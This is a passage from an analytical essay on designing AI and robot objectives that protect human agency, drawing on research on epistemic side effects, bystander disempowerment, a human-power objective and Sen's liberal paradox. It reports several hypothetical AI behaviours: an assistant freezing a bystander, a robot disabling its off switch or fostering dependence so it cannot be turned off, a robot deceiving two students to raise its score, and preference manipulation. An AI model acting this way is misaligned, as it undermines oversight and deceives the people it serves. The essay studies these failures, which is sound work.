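The robot can also reduce someone's agency by changing what she knows. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title phrase for changes to people's knowledge or beliefs that the task didn't specify. For example, if someone eats the cake in the fridge without telling you, you still believe you will have it after dinner, and if someone changes your password, you no longer know how to get into your account.

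To discourage harmful changes, they adapt the reward based on value functions. The original version uses $V(s')$, which assumes that the next person can see the whole state. They replace it with $V(h, s')$, where $h$ is the history of what she has observed. The function needs both inputs because the history determines her actions and the state determines their results.

In their simulated kitchen, the utensils start in a corner cupboard and the dishes in one on the right. The robot needs the utensils and dishes to cook a meal, and it can put them back in either cupboard. A person then comes in for the utensils or the dishes. She expects to find them where they were and can't see through closed doors. The table shows the reward she loses because of what the robot did.

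| What happens next | Robot ignores her | Robot assumes she sees everything | Robot allows for what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She needs the dishes and checks one cupboard | She can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is wet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard holds out-of-date food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A robot that ignores her puts everything in the corner because that is quickest. A robot that assumes she sees everything moves it all to the right-hand cupboard, which would take her fewer steps to reach if she knew it was there. Only the robot that accounts for what she has seen returns each item to its place, and it loses 4 points by doing so. In the wet-floor case, it also walks around the warning sign instead of knocking it over. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), the earlier workshop version,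 explains that a robot that assumes she can see the water also assumes she doesn't need the sign.

The result may depend on the caring coefficient, which was 4.01. If the robot puts everything on the right, the person loses half a point on average, because she is equally likely to want the dishes or the utensils. With a coefficient of 1, the robot would not take even one extra step to prevent that loss.

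The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and the robot knew exactly what she could observe. A real robot would have to guess which cupboard a student will try and whether she saw it put the dishes away. Klassen and colleagues also point out that the method has no explicit model of beliefs, so it has trouble with goals such as finding out where something is. The method also can't directly penalise a false belief, so the robot avoids misleading her only when a mistake would lower her reward.

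The example of the out-of-date food shows why this matters for agency. If the robot leaves the cupboard open, the person notices the food, can't tell that it is old, eats it and becomes ill. The considerate robot closes the door. She stays well because she doesn't know the food is there, and the robot gets the same reward as for any other way of keeping her well. A label with the date would have protected her health and left the decision to her. The robot in the experiment couldn't label the food, but even if it could, this reward would give it no reason to prefer the label to closing the door.

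Rewarding human power directly doesn't remove the problem. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists strategic manipulation of people's beliefs among the possible effects of its own objective. It suggests a penalty for lying about how other people are likely to behave, which would cover one important kind of deception but not the case of the closed cupboard door.

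### What she wants

A robot can also make its job easier by changing what the student wants. Suppose that giving her an hour at the stove is a loss of 4 for the robot and that making dumplings is worth 9 to her, for a total of 5. If the robot instead spends a week remarking that dumplings are a lot of trouble, at a loss of 1, she loses interest in making them and now values ready-made porridge at 7. The total is then 6, so a robot that maximizes the total talks her out of cooking. By her original tastes, the porridge is worth 2 and the total is only 1.

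The considerate reward, as Alamdari and colleagues wrote it, doesn't create this incentive, because the value functions and their probabilities stay the same whatever the robot does. It appears when a designer updates them from the student's later behaviour or uses her satisfaction as the reward. Designers have good reasons to do both, since people's tastes change. Ellis and colleagues make this point about training on human feedback, citing *AI Alignment With Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

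Recommender systems are a familiar case. Klassen and colleagues cite work by Evans and Kasirzadeh on "user tampering", in which a system learns to change its users' opinions and preferences because this keeps them engaged for longer. A system can learn to do this without being programmed to manipulate users or representing their preferences, by trying many recommendations and keeping those followed by more engagement.

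Judging the robot by the student's original tastes has the same drawback as it did with the five friends' restaurants, because some changes in her tastes are her own. She might lose interest in dumplings because a friend taught her to bake or because the robot's remarks wore her down, and the two may look the same in a record of what she eats. A designer who wants to treat them differently has to track how the robot influenced her tastes.

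Empowerment in its original form gives a robot no reason to alter a person's tastes, because it contains no preferences to satisfy. Effective empowerment is less safe because it depends on what she actually does. If she makes tea every morning, her choice carries no information and her effective empowerment is zero, even if she could make something else. A robot rewarded for her effective empowerment would therefore gain by making her habits less predictable, if it could influence them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe more generally that someone pursuing a goal tends to act predictably, while producing as much information as possible requires randomness.

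Designers could test for these incentives by simulating two students who start with the same tastes and habits, but only one of whom is swayed by what the robot says. If the robot mentions dumplings more often to that student, it has learned to use its influence over her.

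## Protecting the agency of several people at once

When two students want the same stove, a robot can give one of them more options by leaving the other with fewer. If it keeps the stove free for the student learning to make dumplings, the student who wants porridge has to wait or go without. A designer who could measure one person's agency perfectly would still have to decide how to divide agency among everyone the robot affects.

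### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one person, the user, in a space shared with another person, the bystander, who never agreed to have it there. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few good meeting rooms. It has no information about what the manager's colleagues need, and its objective doesn't penalize leaving them unable to arrange their own meetings.

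The assistant learns to maximise the user's effective empowerment, the version that depends on how people actually behave. Let $J_U(\pi_A)$ be the discounted total of the user's effective empowerment over an episode in which the assistant follows policy $\pi_A$, and let $J_B(\pi_A)$ be the same total for the bystander. The bystander's total plays no part in training. The researchers calculate it afterwards and compare it with what she would have had with a reference assistant in the same place:

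$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

If $D_B$ is above zero, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

This measure can detect losses that a list of reachable states would miss. In the served kitchen, for example, breakfast still arrives, but nothing the student does affects it.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's empowerment from then on by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over the states it visits, with later visits discounted. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then

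$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}} \;\Rightarrow\; D_B > 0.$$

If the robot makes three extra trade-offs in an evening that each lower the bystander's total by at least 0.5 bits, and she gains at most 1 bit from everything else, she ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. The proof mostly consists of adding up effects, because $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ covers every effect that the other terms leave out. The inequality is useful in practice because it draws attention to how often an assistant takes opportunities for these trade-offs, which can determine whether the bystander is harmed in a given room. The size of the user's gain, $\delta_U$, doesn't appear in the inequality, so the bystander can lose a great deal for a very small benefit to the user.

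### What happened in the grids

To measure how often this happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5×5 rooms with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, earn a point for reaching it, then get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes out of the way.

They tried four kinds of assistant, with 100 random layouts for each. The first has a body and can only push the boxes next to it. The second can also pull them. The third has no body and can move any box at any time. The fourth is like the third but can also freeze the bystander for three steps. They trained each kind either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

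| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two assistants with bodies, but it made a large difference for the two without. Greater capability didn't always lead to more harm. When the empowerment-maximising assistant could move any box, its rate of harm fell from 56% to 31%, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander.

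The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise interfering with its model of the user. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze her, since its calculation already assumed that she moved at random.

Other harms looked more like clumsiness. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode while she kept trying to reach it. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box.

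The corner case shows how much the results depend on the reference assistant, which acts at random in these experiments. Leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move it. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one might have caused no loss. The reference also changes from row to row. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. The 27% and the 31% are therefore not strictly comparable.

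The percentages also come from a particular set of rooms, generated so that the user starts in a spot hemmed in by boxes. Each layout where the bystander lost empowerment counts equally, whether the loss was small or nearly total. The empowerment estimate covers only the next three steps and assumes that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random, so it would not account for an assistant standing by the door, ready to block it. Still, the experiments show that an assistant can learn to harm a bystander without being rewarded for it, and that changing only the assistant's objective can change how often it does.

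### Adding the bystander's empowerment

One remedy is to train the assistant to maximise $J_U + J_B$, the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where a person has to pick up a key before entering the goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only $J_U$ disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest.

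As a result, the user's reward fell significantly across the 106 layouts, and the bystander's rose significantly. The paper doesn't give overall sizes for these two changes, so its results don't show whether the pair gained or lost in total. It suggests that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for its user to preserve someone else's agency may fit society's values better, but it leaves open whose interests the assistant ought to serve.

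Equal weights are also only one possible choice, and the method gets harder with more people because the assistant has to know what actions each bystander can take. Adding people's bits also ignores how unequally they are distributed. Bits are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the numbers of results people can reliably bring about. If one person can choose among 128 results (7 bits) and another between 2 (1 bit), the joint objective treats this as equally good as two people each choosing among 16 (4 bits each), although the person with 1 bit has almost no choice left.

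### Power in layers

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham designed an objective that does distinguish these situations. They published it in 2025 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and reworked it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their robot has no task of its own. It tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals, without guessing which goals they currently have. The objective has several layers, each condensing the one below it.

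The bottom layer concerns one person and one possible goal. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what she wanted, such as all the states with finished dumplings. Her capability to attain it from state $s$ is

$$C_h(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal and not in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_h(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

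where $h$ stands for the person, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. This is the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced for delay. The calculation uses a model of how she would really behave, mistakes included.

This layer measures whether she gets what she wanted, so it detects failures that empowerment misses. Suppose a robot gives her four labelled buttons for four breakfasts but has crossed the wires, so that no button delivers the breakfast on its label. Her choice of button still completely determines which breakfast arrives, so her empowerment is 2 bits, but she never gets the breakfast she wants if she follows the labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same kind of rewiring to prove that an observer could learn everything about a person's goal from the outcome even though she never attains it.

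The next layer adds up her capabilities across all the goals she might have and expresses the result in bits:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$. Ignoring delay, a student who is certain to succeed at any one of four breakfasts has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If she would succeed at whichever one she chose only half the time, the sum is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and she has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, the same as someone with a single certain outcome.

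Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Relabeling goals or adding one she can't reach mustn't change her power. Moving capability from a goal she is unlikely to attain to one she is likely to attain must increase her power, which forces $\zeta$ above 1. A delay that shrinks all her capabilities by the same factor mustn't change which situations rank higher. When two parts of her life don't interact, her power must be the sum of her power in each, which leads to the logarithm.

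### Combining several people

The layer that deals with distribution is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $\xi$, which is above zero, sets how strongly the score favours people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, two people who have 4 bits each score

$$-\log_2\left(2^{-4} + 2^{-4}\right) = -\log_2 2^{-3} = 3.$$

If one has 7 bits and the other has 1, the score is $-\log_2(2^{-7} + 2^{-1}) \approx 0.98$. The table also shows two ways to improve this score.

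| Power of the two people | Sum of bits | Score $P$ with $\xi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 and 1 | 8 | 0.98 |
| 8 and 1 | 9 | 0.99 |
| 7 and 2 | 9 | 1.96 |

An extra bit for the person who has 7 adds almost nothing to $P$, while an extra bit for the person who has 1 adds nearly a full point. An assistant following this rule would also refuse some trades that it would make under the joint objective. For example, if it can raise its user from 3 bits to 5 by cutting a bystander from 3 to 2, the sum rises from 6 to 7, but $P$ falls from 2 to about 1.83.

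The axioms for this layer resemble those for social welfare functions, with power in place of welfare. The score must not depend on who has which amount of power, and it must rise when anyone's power rises and nobody else's falls. Adding an all-powerful person to the group must not change the score. The score must also either favour transfers of power from a stronger person to a weaker one, or ensure that some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to another who started out equally powerful.

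One consequence is a protection for a person's last choice. Someone with 1 bit can choose between two certain outcomes, and she loses that choice if she drops to 0. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for this loss, as long as $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, the guarantee holds for only one other person. For example, if ten students have 1 bit each, the score at $\xi = 1$ is about −2.32. If the robot takes away one student's last choice and raises the other nine to 3 bits, the score rises to about −1.09, so the robot has a reason to do it. Protecting her against any gain to the other nine requires $2^{\xi} \ge 10$, or $\xi \ge 3.32$. A designer who wants this protection therefore has to know the size of the group before choosing $\xi$.

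The score also falls whenever the group grows, since each person adds a positive term to the sum. If a designer leaves out the person with 1 bit and keeps only the person with 7 bits, the score rises from 0.98 to 7. The score therefore rewards excluding the weakest even more strongly than average welfare does. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts will be a problem in large settings, as it is in welfare theory.

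Anonymity makes the objective an odd fit for a personal assistant. If the user has 7 bits of power and her neighbour has 1, the robot she bought will spend most of its effort on the neighbour. To avoid this, Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could instead help its user in the ordinary way but rule out actions expected to leave the group's total long-term power lower than if the present level continued. This is closer to Alamdari and colleagues' proposal, since their agent keeps its own goal. But a rule about the group's total would still let the robot take power from one bystander if it gave enough to others.

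### Time, uncertainty and a soft choice

The last part of the score looks ahead from the present state $s_t$. It first condenses one possible future into a number $D$, which is larger when people have less power, and then allows for uncertainty about which future will happen:

$$D = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_r^{k}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}, \qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $k$ counts the steps from now. The robot's discount factor $\gamma_r$ sets how much it cares about later power. The parameter $\eta$, which is unrelated to the $\eta$ in the disempowerment theorem, makes the robot prefer steady power to fluctuating power, and $\rho$ makes it averse to uncertainty. With $\eta = \rho = 1$ and no discounting, two days with $P$ at 2 score 1, while a day at 3 and then a day at 1 score about 0.68. For a single day, an even chance of 3 or 1 scores about 1.68, while a certain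 2 scores 2.

The axioms determine less here than in the middle layers. They allow three forms each for time and for uncertainty, so someone could accept every axiom and still build a robot that takes risks with people's power. Heitzig and Potham choose the forms that discourage risk and inequality over time. For the chance of attaining a goal, the axioms leave two functions open, and the researchers choose the simplest version.

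The robot then chooses among its actions with probabilities

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}, \qquad Q_r(s,a) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right]$$

so better actions are more likely but not certain. The purpose is to limit the damage if the measure of power leaves out something important, because a robot that maximised a flawed measure would push the flaw as far as it could go.

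Because of this softness, the robot sometimes chooses the worse action. At $\beta_r = 5$, an action that is one bit better is $2^5 = 32$ times as likely to be chosen. If washing the chopping board is one bit better than leaving it dirty, and those are the robot's only options, it leaves the board dirty about one night in 33. The 2025 paper raises a more serious case, in which a robot that has gained control of a switch that destroys the world will flip it with some small probability.

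### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham predict that such a robot would follow instructions and useful norms, accept correction and hesitate before irreversible changes. They support these predictions partly with proofs of four results about behaviour, all for stylised situations with a single human.

The robot would avoid overwhelming her with choices, whereas one that maximised her empowerment would offer as many as it could. The best number of options is about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, where $\beta_h$ describes how reliably she picks the option that suits her goal. With $\zeta = 2$, that is about 6 options when $\beta_h = 2$ and 19 when $\beta_h = 3$.

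The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose she gives the wrong command 10% of the time and $\gamma_h = 0.99$. If the robot obeys at once, her capability to get what she wants is about 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when her answers differ, her capability rises to about 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly because of the added delay. Confirmation matters more when the action is irreversible, since waiting leaves her free to change her mind.

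Another proof shows that if the robot can commit to a policy in advance, doing so is at least as good as not committing, because a person can plan around what she knows it will do. The proof assumes that she is perfectly rational and that the robot can communicate the whole policy.

The result about off switches is less reassuring, because the robot may disable them. In most settings it leaves the pause button working but disables the button that destroys it, since its destruction would permanently end the power its help gives people. In a numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's baseline power from 90 to 100, and it leaves the pause button on only if it expects her to use it less than about one time in eleven. The more people rely on the robot, the stronger its reason to disable both buttons. If the students have forgotten how to cook after a year of its dinners, they may no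 longer be able to turn it off. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might break down or turn against people at some small rate, which would discourage it from making them dependent.

The predictions about groups rest on informal arguments and worked cases. For example, on a road where most drivers expect others to keep right, a robot that drove on the left would cause collisions, which reduce people's later power, so it keeps right. This argument gives the robot a reason to follow a norm only if the norm helps people attain their goals.

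The robot cares about equal power and would usually split a resource equally between two people, but this depends on how the resource turns into power. If someone's power in bits is the square of her share, half the resource gives her only a quarter of the power that all of it would, and the best policy at $\xi = 1$ is to give everything to one person.

Concern for the weaker person can give an agent a reason to deceive. In an example from the 2025 paper, each of two people can insist or give way, and each does better to give way if she expects the other to insist. When their beliefs are correct, one insists and is certain to attain her goal, while the other gives way and has a 1 in 3 chance. If each wrongly believes the other will insist, both give way and each has a 3 in 4 chance. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the false beliefs raise $P$ from about −3.3 to −1.8. A robot in the kitchen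 could therefore raise $P$ by telling each of two students that the other was about to take the stove.

### Tests so far

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, with one robot and one simulated human in a small grid. The robot didn't know the human's goal, which was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging evidence that concern for human power can produce useful help, but with only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the robot would distribute power among several people. The August 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

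In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, compared individual power with empowerment and with how much a person's behaviour reveals about her goal. They prove that high individual power guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, but not the reverse. In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time. The researchers don't claim that any of the three would be a safe objective by itself. The simulations also involved only one human, so they didn't test the formula for combining people's power.

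The rooms that Yang and colleagues built would be a good place to test it. Researchers could train an assistant on $P$ instead of the sum, then check whether the assistant prevents the bystander's losses in more than 52% of the affected layouts and measure how much reward the user loses.

### What the designer has to supply

The objective needs a world model that lists the people, their possible actions and the likely results. Nobody could write one by hand for every situation, so *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the task. For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of the 135 generated world models ran correctly, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Structural similarity to the reference averaged 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match, and the main error was adding structure that the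 reference didn't have.

Some of those mismatches may be harmless, since a generated world model can divide a situation into finer steps than the reference and still be reasonable. The language models also had their reasoning turned off and were scored on their first attempts. But a program that runs without errors is poor evidence that the world model is right. If the world model leaves out the night cleaner, the robot will ignore her power while calculating everyone else's precisely.

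The robot also needs a model of how people would act if they had each possible goal. A modest error in this model can change the robot's behaviour considerably. For example, using a $\beta_h$ of 3 instead of 2 triples the number of options it offers. In the 2025 version, people are modelled as expecting the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments, not because it is realistic. The assumption makes the resulting number harder to interpret as a measurement of anyone's power, though it may be a sensible way to shape a robot's incentives.

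Finally, the designer has to choose the set of possible goals. The robot doesn't need to know which goal a student has, which avoids many of the problems with inferring preferences, but the result depends on how finely the designer divides the goals, as it does with a list of tasks. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding this choice by treating every possible state as a goal. In the kitchen with the five lamps, each combination of lamp settings would then be a goal, and the student would again appear to have 5 bits of power. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, but the weights on cooking goals would then fall when someone gave up cooking, as the probabilities in the options reward would.

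Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to check on people's power after a system is in use. An operator can use records of past interactions to compare how often people achieved their goals with how often they would have done so by chance. A university could do this by asking students what they came into the kitchen to make and whether they managed it. These records would leave out the student with the nut allergy, because she eats in her room.

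## When protecting agency and raising welfare conflict

A robot that divides power fairly among ten students may still have to choose between one student's decision and the group's welfare. Suppose a student books the stove for an hour to practise making dumplings, and the robot estimates that the other nine would gain more from that hour than she would lose. Under the definition, the robot must ensure her agency "in service of the social welfare of the collective". If letting her keep the stove lowers the group's welfare, the robot appears free to take it away.

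A defender could reply that overriding people usually lowers welfare, because they resent it and stop making plans, and because the robot may be wrong about what is good for them. A careful designer would include these considerations in the robot's estimates, but the total will sometimes still favor overriding her. A defender could also read the protection of agency as a separate duty that holds whatever the total is, but then the words "in service of" would have no effect.

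### The garden and the fence

The simulated garden that Alamdari and colleagues use to illustrate caring coefficients shows the conflict well. Alice, who owns the garden, loses 20 points when someone crosses it. With a fence, the agent loses 50 points and Bob, who is heading for the same exit, has to take a longer route. Each walker loses 1 point per step.

The paper doesn't give the lengths of the paths, so suppose going round takes 4 extra steps and Alice loses 20 points each time someone crosses. Bob takes the short path unless there is a fence. The table shows what each of them loses, leaving out the steps everyone must take anyway.

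| What the agent does | Agent | Alice | Bob | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the garden | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Walks round it | −4 | −20 | 0 | −24 |
| Builds the fence and walks round | −54 | 0 | −4 | −58 |

The agent gives itself and Bob a coefficient of 1. If its coefficient for Alice is $\alpha_2$, the three choices score

$$-40\alpha_2, \qquad -4 - 20\alpha_2, \qquad -58.$$

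At $\alpha_2 = 0$, walking through has the best score. At $\alpha_2 = 1$, the scores are −40 for walking through, −24 for going round and −58 for building the fence, so the agent goes round. At $\alpha_2 = 10$, they are −400, −204 and −58, so it builds the fence. The agent switches to going round when $\alpha_2$ passes 0.2 and to building the fence when $\alpha_2$ passes 2.7.

Compared with walking round, the fence leaves Alice 20 points better off, the agent 50 worse off and Bob 4 worse off, so the unweighted total falls by 34. It also closes a route that Bob would have used. His value function counts this as four extra steps, the same as if a fallen tree had blocked the path. It doesn't reflect that a robot closed the route without asking him.

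A supporter of the definition can call this fence a mistake, because it limits Bob and makes the group worse off. That answer fails if building the fence takes only 10 points from the agent. The total with the fence would then be −18, compared with −24 for walking round, so an agent with equal coefficients would build it, even though it would limit Bob just as much as the original fence.

Equal coefficients don't protect Alice's control of her garden either. When the fence takes 50 points, the agent walks round and lets Bob trample the flowers, because stopping him would lower the total. Someone who thinks the garden is Alice's to control would find it odd that her say over it depends on how many points a fence takes.

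### The liberal paradox

Leaving each person a few private decisions and deciding everything else by the group's welfare does not always resolve the conflict. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) examines whether a rule for turning individual rankings into group choices can meet three conditions, and proves that even a tiny private sphere can conflict with one of the weakest principles about welfare.

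- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule has to work for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group must prefer it too.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people must each have at least one pair of outcomes that they alone decide between. Whichever of the two that person prefers, the group must prefer as well.

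According to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000), economists normally assume that any reasonable notion of social welfare satisfies the Pareto principle. Minimal liberalism is also a weak requirement. In Sen's example, you should be free to choose whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community wants you to sleep on your back.

His proof uses two people, whom he calls Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that was once banned as obscene. There are three possible outcomes:

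- $a$: Prude reads the book.
- $b$: Lewd reads it.
- $c$: Nobody reads it.

Prude would like nobody to read the book ($c$). If someone must, he would rather read it himself ($a$) than let Lewd enjoy it ($b$), so he ranks the outcomes $c$, $a$, $b$. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would get even more enjoyment from Prude having to read it, so he ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$.

Prude has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He prefers that nobody read it, so the group must rank $c$ above $a$. Lewd has the same right over his own reading, and he prefers reading the book to nobody reading it, so the group must rank $b$ above $c$. Both prefer $a$ to $b$, so by the Pareto principle the group must rank $a$ above $b$. As Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* describes it, society then prefers $c$ to $a$, $a$ to $b$, and $b$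 to $c$. The rule can't choose any outcome because each is ranked below another.

The same thing can happen when the two private decisions have no outcome in common. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined two neighbours who each choose the colour of their own house. Each wants his favourite colour, but wants even more for the other to live with an ugly one. If both choose freely, they get their favourite colours, though both would have preferred two ugly houses.

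### What the definition gives up

Suppose a household robot has to decide what happens to the book, and it knows how much each outcome is worth to each person.

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$: Prude reads | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| $b$: Lewd reads | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $c$: nobody reads | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A robot that maximises total welfare makes Prude read a book he would rather not read, because Lewd's amusement outweighs Prude's discomfort. If each person decided for himself whether to read it, Lewd would and Prude wouldn't, which is the outcome with the lowest total welfare of the three.

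Changing the coefficients doesn't help, because the robot overrides one person's choice whenever both coefficients are positive. Both people prefer $a$ to $b$, so $a$ then scores higher than $b$. If the robot's coefficient for Prude is more than twice its coefficient for Lewd, it throws the book away, which overrides Lewd's choice instead of Prude's.

The definition gives up minimal liberalism. A weighted sum of welfare with positive weights works for any set of numbers and always respects unanimous gains, so by Sen's theorem it can't also guarantee two people a private decision each. It will often respect their private decisions anyway. In the table, the sum overrides Prude because his reading the book instead of leaving it alone adds 6 to Lewd's welfare and takes only 3 from Prude's. If it added less than 3 to Lewd's, the total would favour leaving Prude alone. Cases like this should be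 rare, because most people care much less about a neighbour's reading than the neighbour does, but Prude's freedom still depends on how strongly other people feel about what he reads.

However, the definition doesn't equate welfare with preferences, so a designer could exclude Lewd's pleasure in Prude's discomfort from Lewd's welfare. The robot might then choose $b$ although both people prefer $a$, which would violate the Pareto principle as Sen stated it. It would respect both private decisions here, but only because of what the designer chose to count as welfare. If the designer also thought that reading novels was good for Prude, the robot would again make him read.

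### Rights, waivers and nosy preferences

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied by rejecting Sen's view of a right as the power to decide how the group ranks two outcomes. He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what others may do to someone, whatever the results. On his account, people first exercise their rights, fixing some features of the world, and the group's ranking applies only to what is still open. Once Prude decides not to read and Lewd decides to read, nothing is left for the Pareto principle to rank.

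Mihai Ungureanu argues that Sen's framework can't represent Nozick's side constraints. The framework uses only people's rankings of outcomes, so "Lewd has the book" counts as the same outcome whether he picked it up himself or a robot assigned it to him. The considerate reward likewise depends on the state the agent leaves, not on whose decision led to it.

Nozick's reply gives a robot clear instructions, but Prude and Lewd still end up with an outcome that both like less than another one. Someone who accepts side constraints has to concede that letting people run their own lives sometimes has this result.

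Gibbard tried to avoid this by letting people waive their rights. Prude can insist on not reading the book, but then Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better to waive his right, and the two could agree that he will read the book and Lewd won't. Gibbard showed that a weaker form of liberalism, which lets people waive their rights in situations like this, is compatible with the Pareto principle however people rank the outcomes.

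People often make agreements of this kind, but a robot could misuse the idea. If it estimates that Prude would waive his right, it might hand him the book without asking him. The waiver respects his agency only if he makes it himself. The agreement is also awkward to enforce, because Prude would still rather not read the book and somebody would have to watch him to make sure he did.

Another reply is to restrict people's preferences. The economist Julian Blau proved that the paradox arises only when people have nosy preferences, meaning preferences about other people's private choices. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect each other's choices. A designer could try to build in this respect by deleting the nosy parts of people's value functions. Prude would then lose 3 by reading the book and Lewd would gain 3, so Lewd would get it.

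To delete the nosy parts, the designer has to know which choices are private. Alice, distressed about her flowers, has a preference about where Bob walks, and the student with the nut allergy has a preference about what other people chop. Neither is being nosy, but that judgement assumes an account of what belongs to whom.

Relying on people not to be nosy has another weakness. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican view, a person isn't free if others could interfere with her whenever they liked, even if they happen to leave her alone. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this kind of freedom runs into a version of Sen's paradox, and that a republican can't easily escape by restricting preferences. This seems to be because republicans object to freedom that depends on the neighbours' good nature. They would also object to a robot that left the dumpling maker alone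 each evening because the totals happened to favour her.

### Three ways to repair the clause

A designer who wants to keep the rest of the definition could, for example, count agency as part of welfare, as Sen later did in his capability approach. He judges how well off someone is partly by her capabilities, which are her real opportunities to do and be things she has reason to value. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but the person who fasts could eat, and Sen counts that as a difference in how well off they are.

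Another possibility is to make agency a constraint, so that the robot raises welfare as far as it can without taking away anyone's control over a protected set of decisions. The designer could also drop welfare and make agency the sole objective, as Heitzig and Potham do with human power. Cases of paternalism are a reason to strengthen these protections of agency, while cases of harmful goals are a reason to weaken them.

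### When someone chooses badly for herself

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Suppose the dumpling maker wants to cook until two in the morning, knowing she has an exam the next day. The robot estimates that her welfare would be 6 higher if it locked the stove and she went to bed. If the estimate is right, the original definition seems to favour locking the stove, since her welfare is part of the group's and nobody else loses anything.

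If agency counts as part of welfare, the robot can weigh it against the 6. It leaves the stove on if making her own decision is worth 8 to her, but locks it if that is worth only 4. This repair counts the loss of agency against paternalism but doesn't rule paternalism out, and the designer chooses how much weight the loss gets. That weight also has to suit choices of very different importance, since being stopped from cooking late one night matters less than being stopped from dropping out of university.

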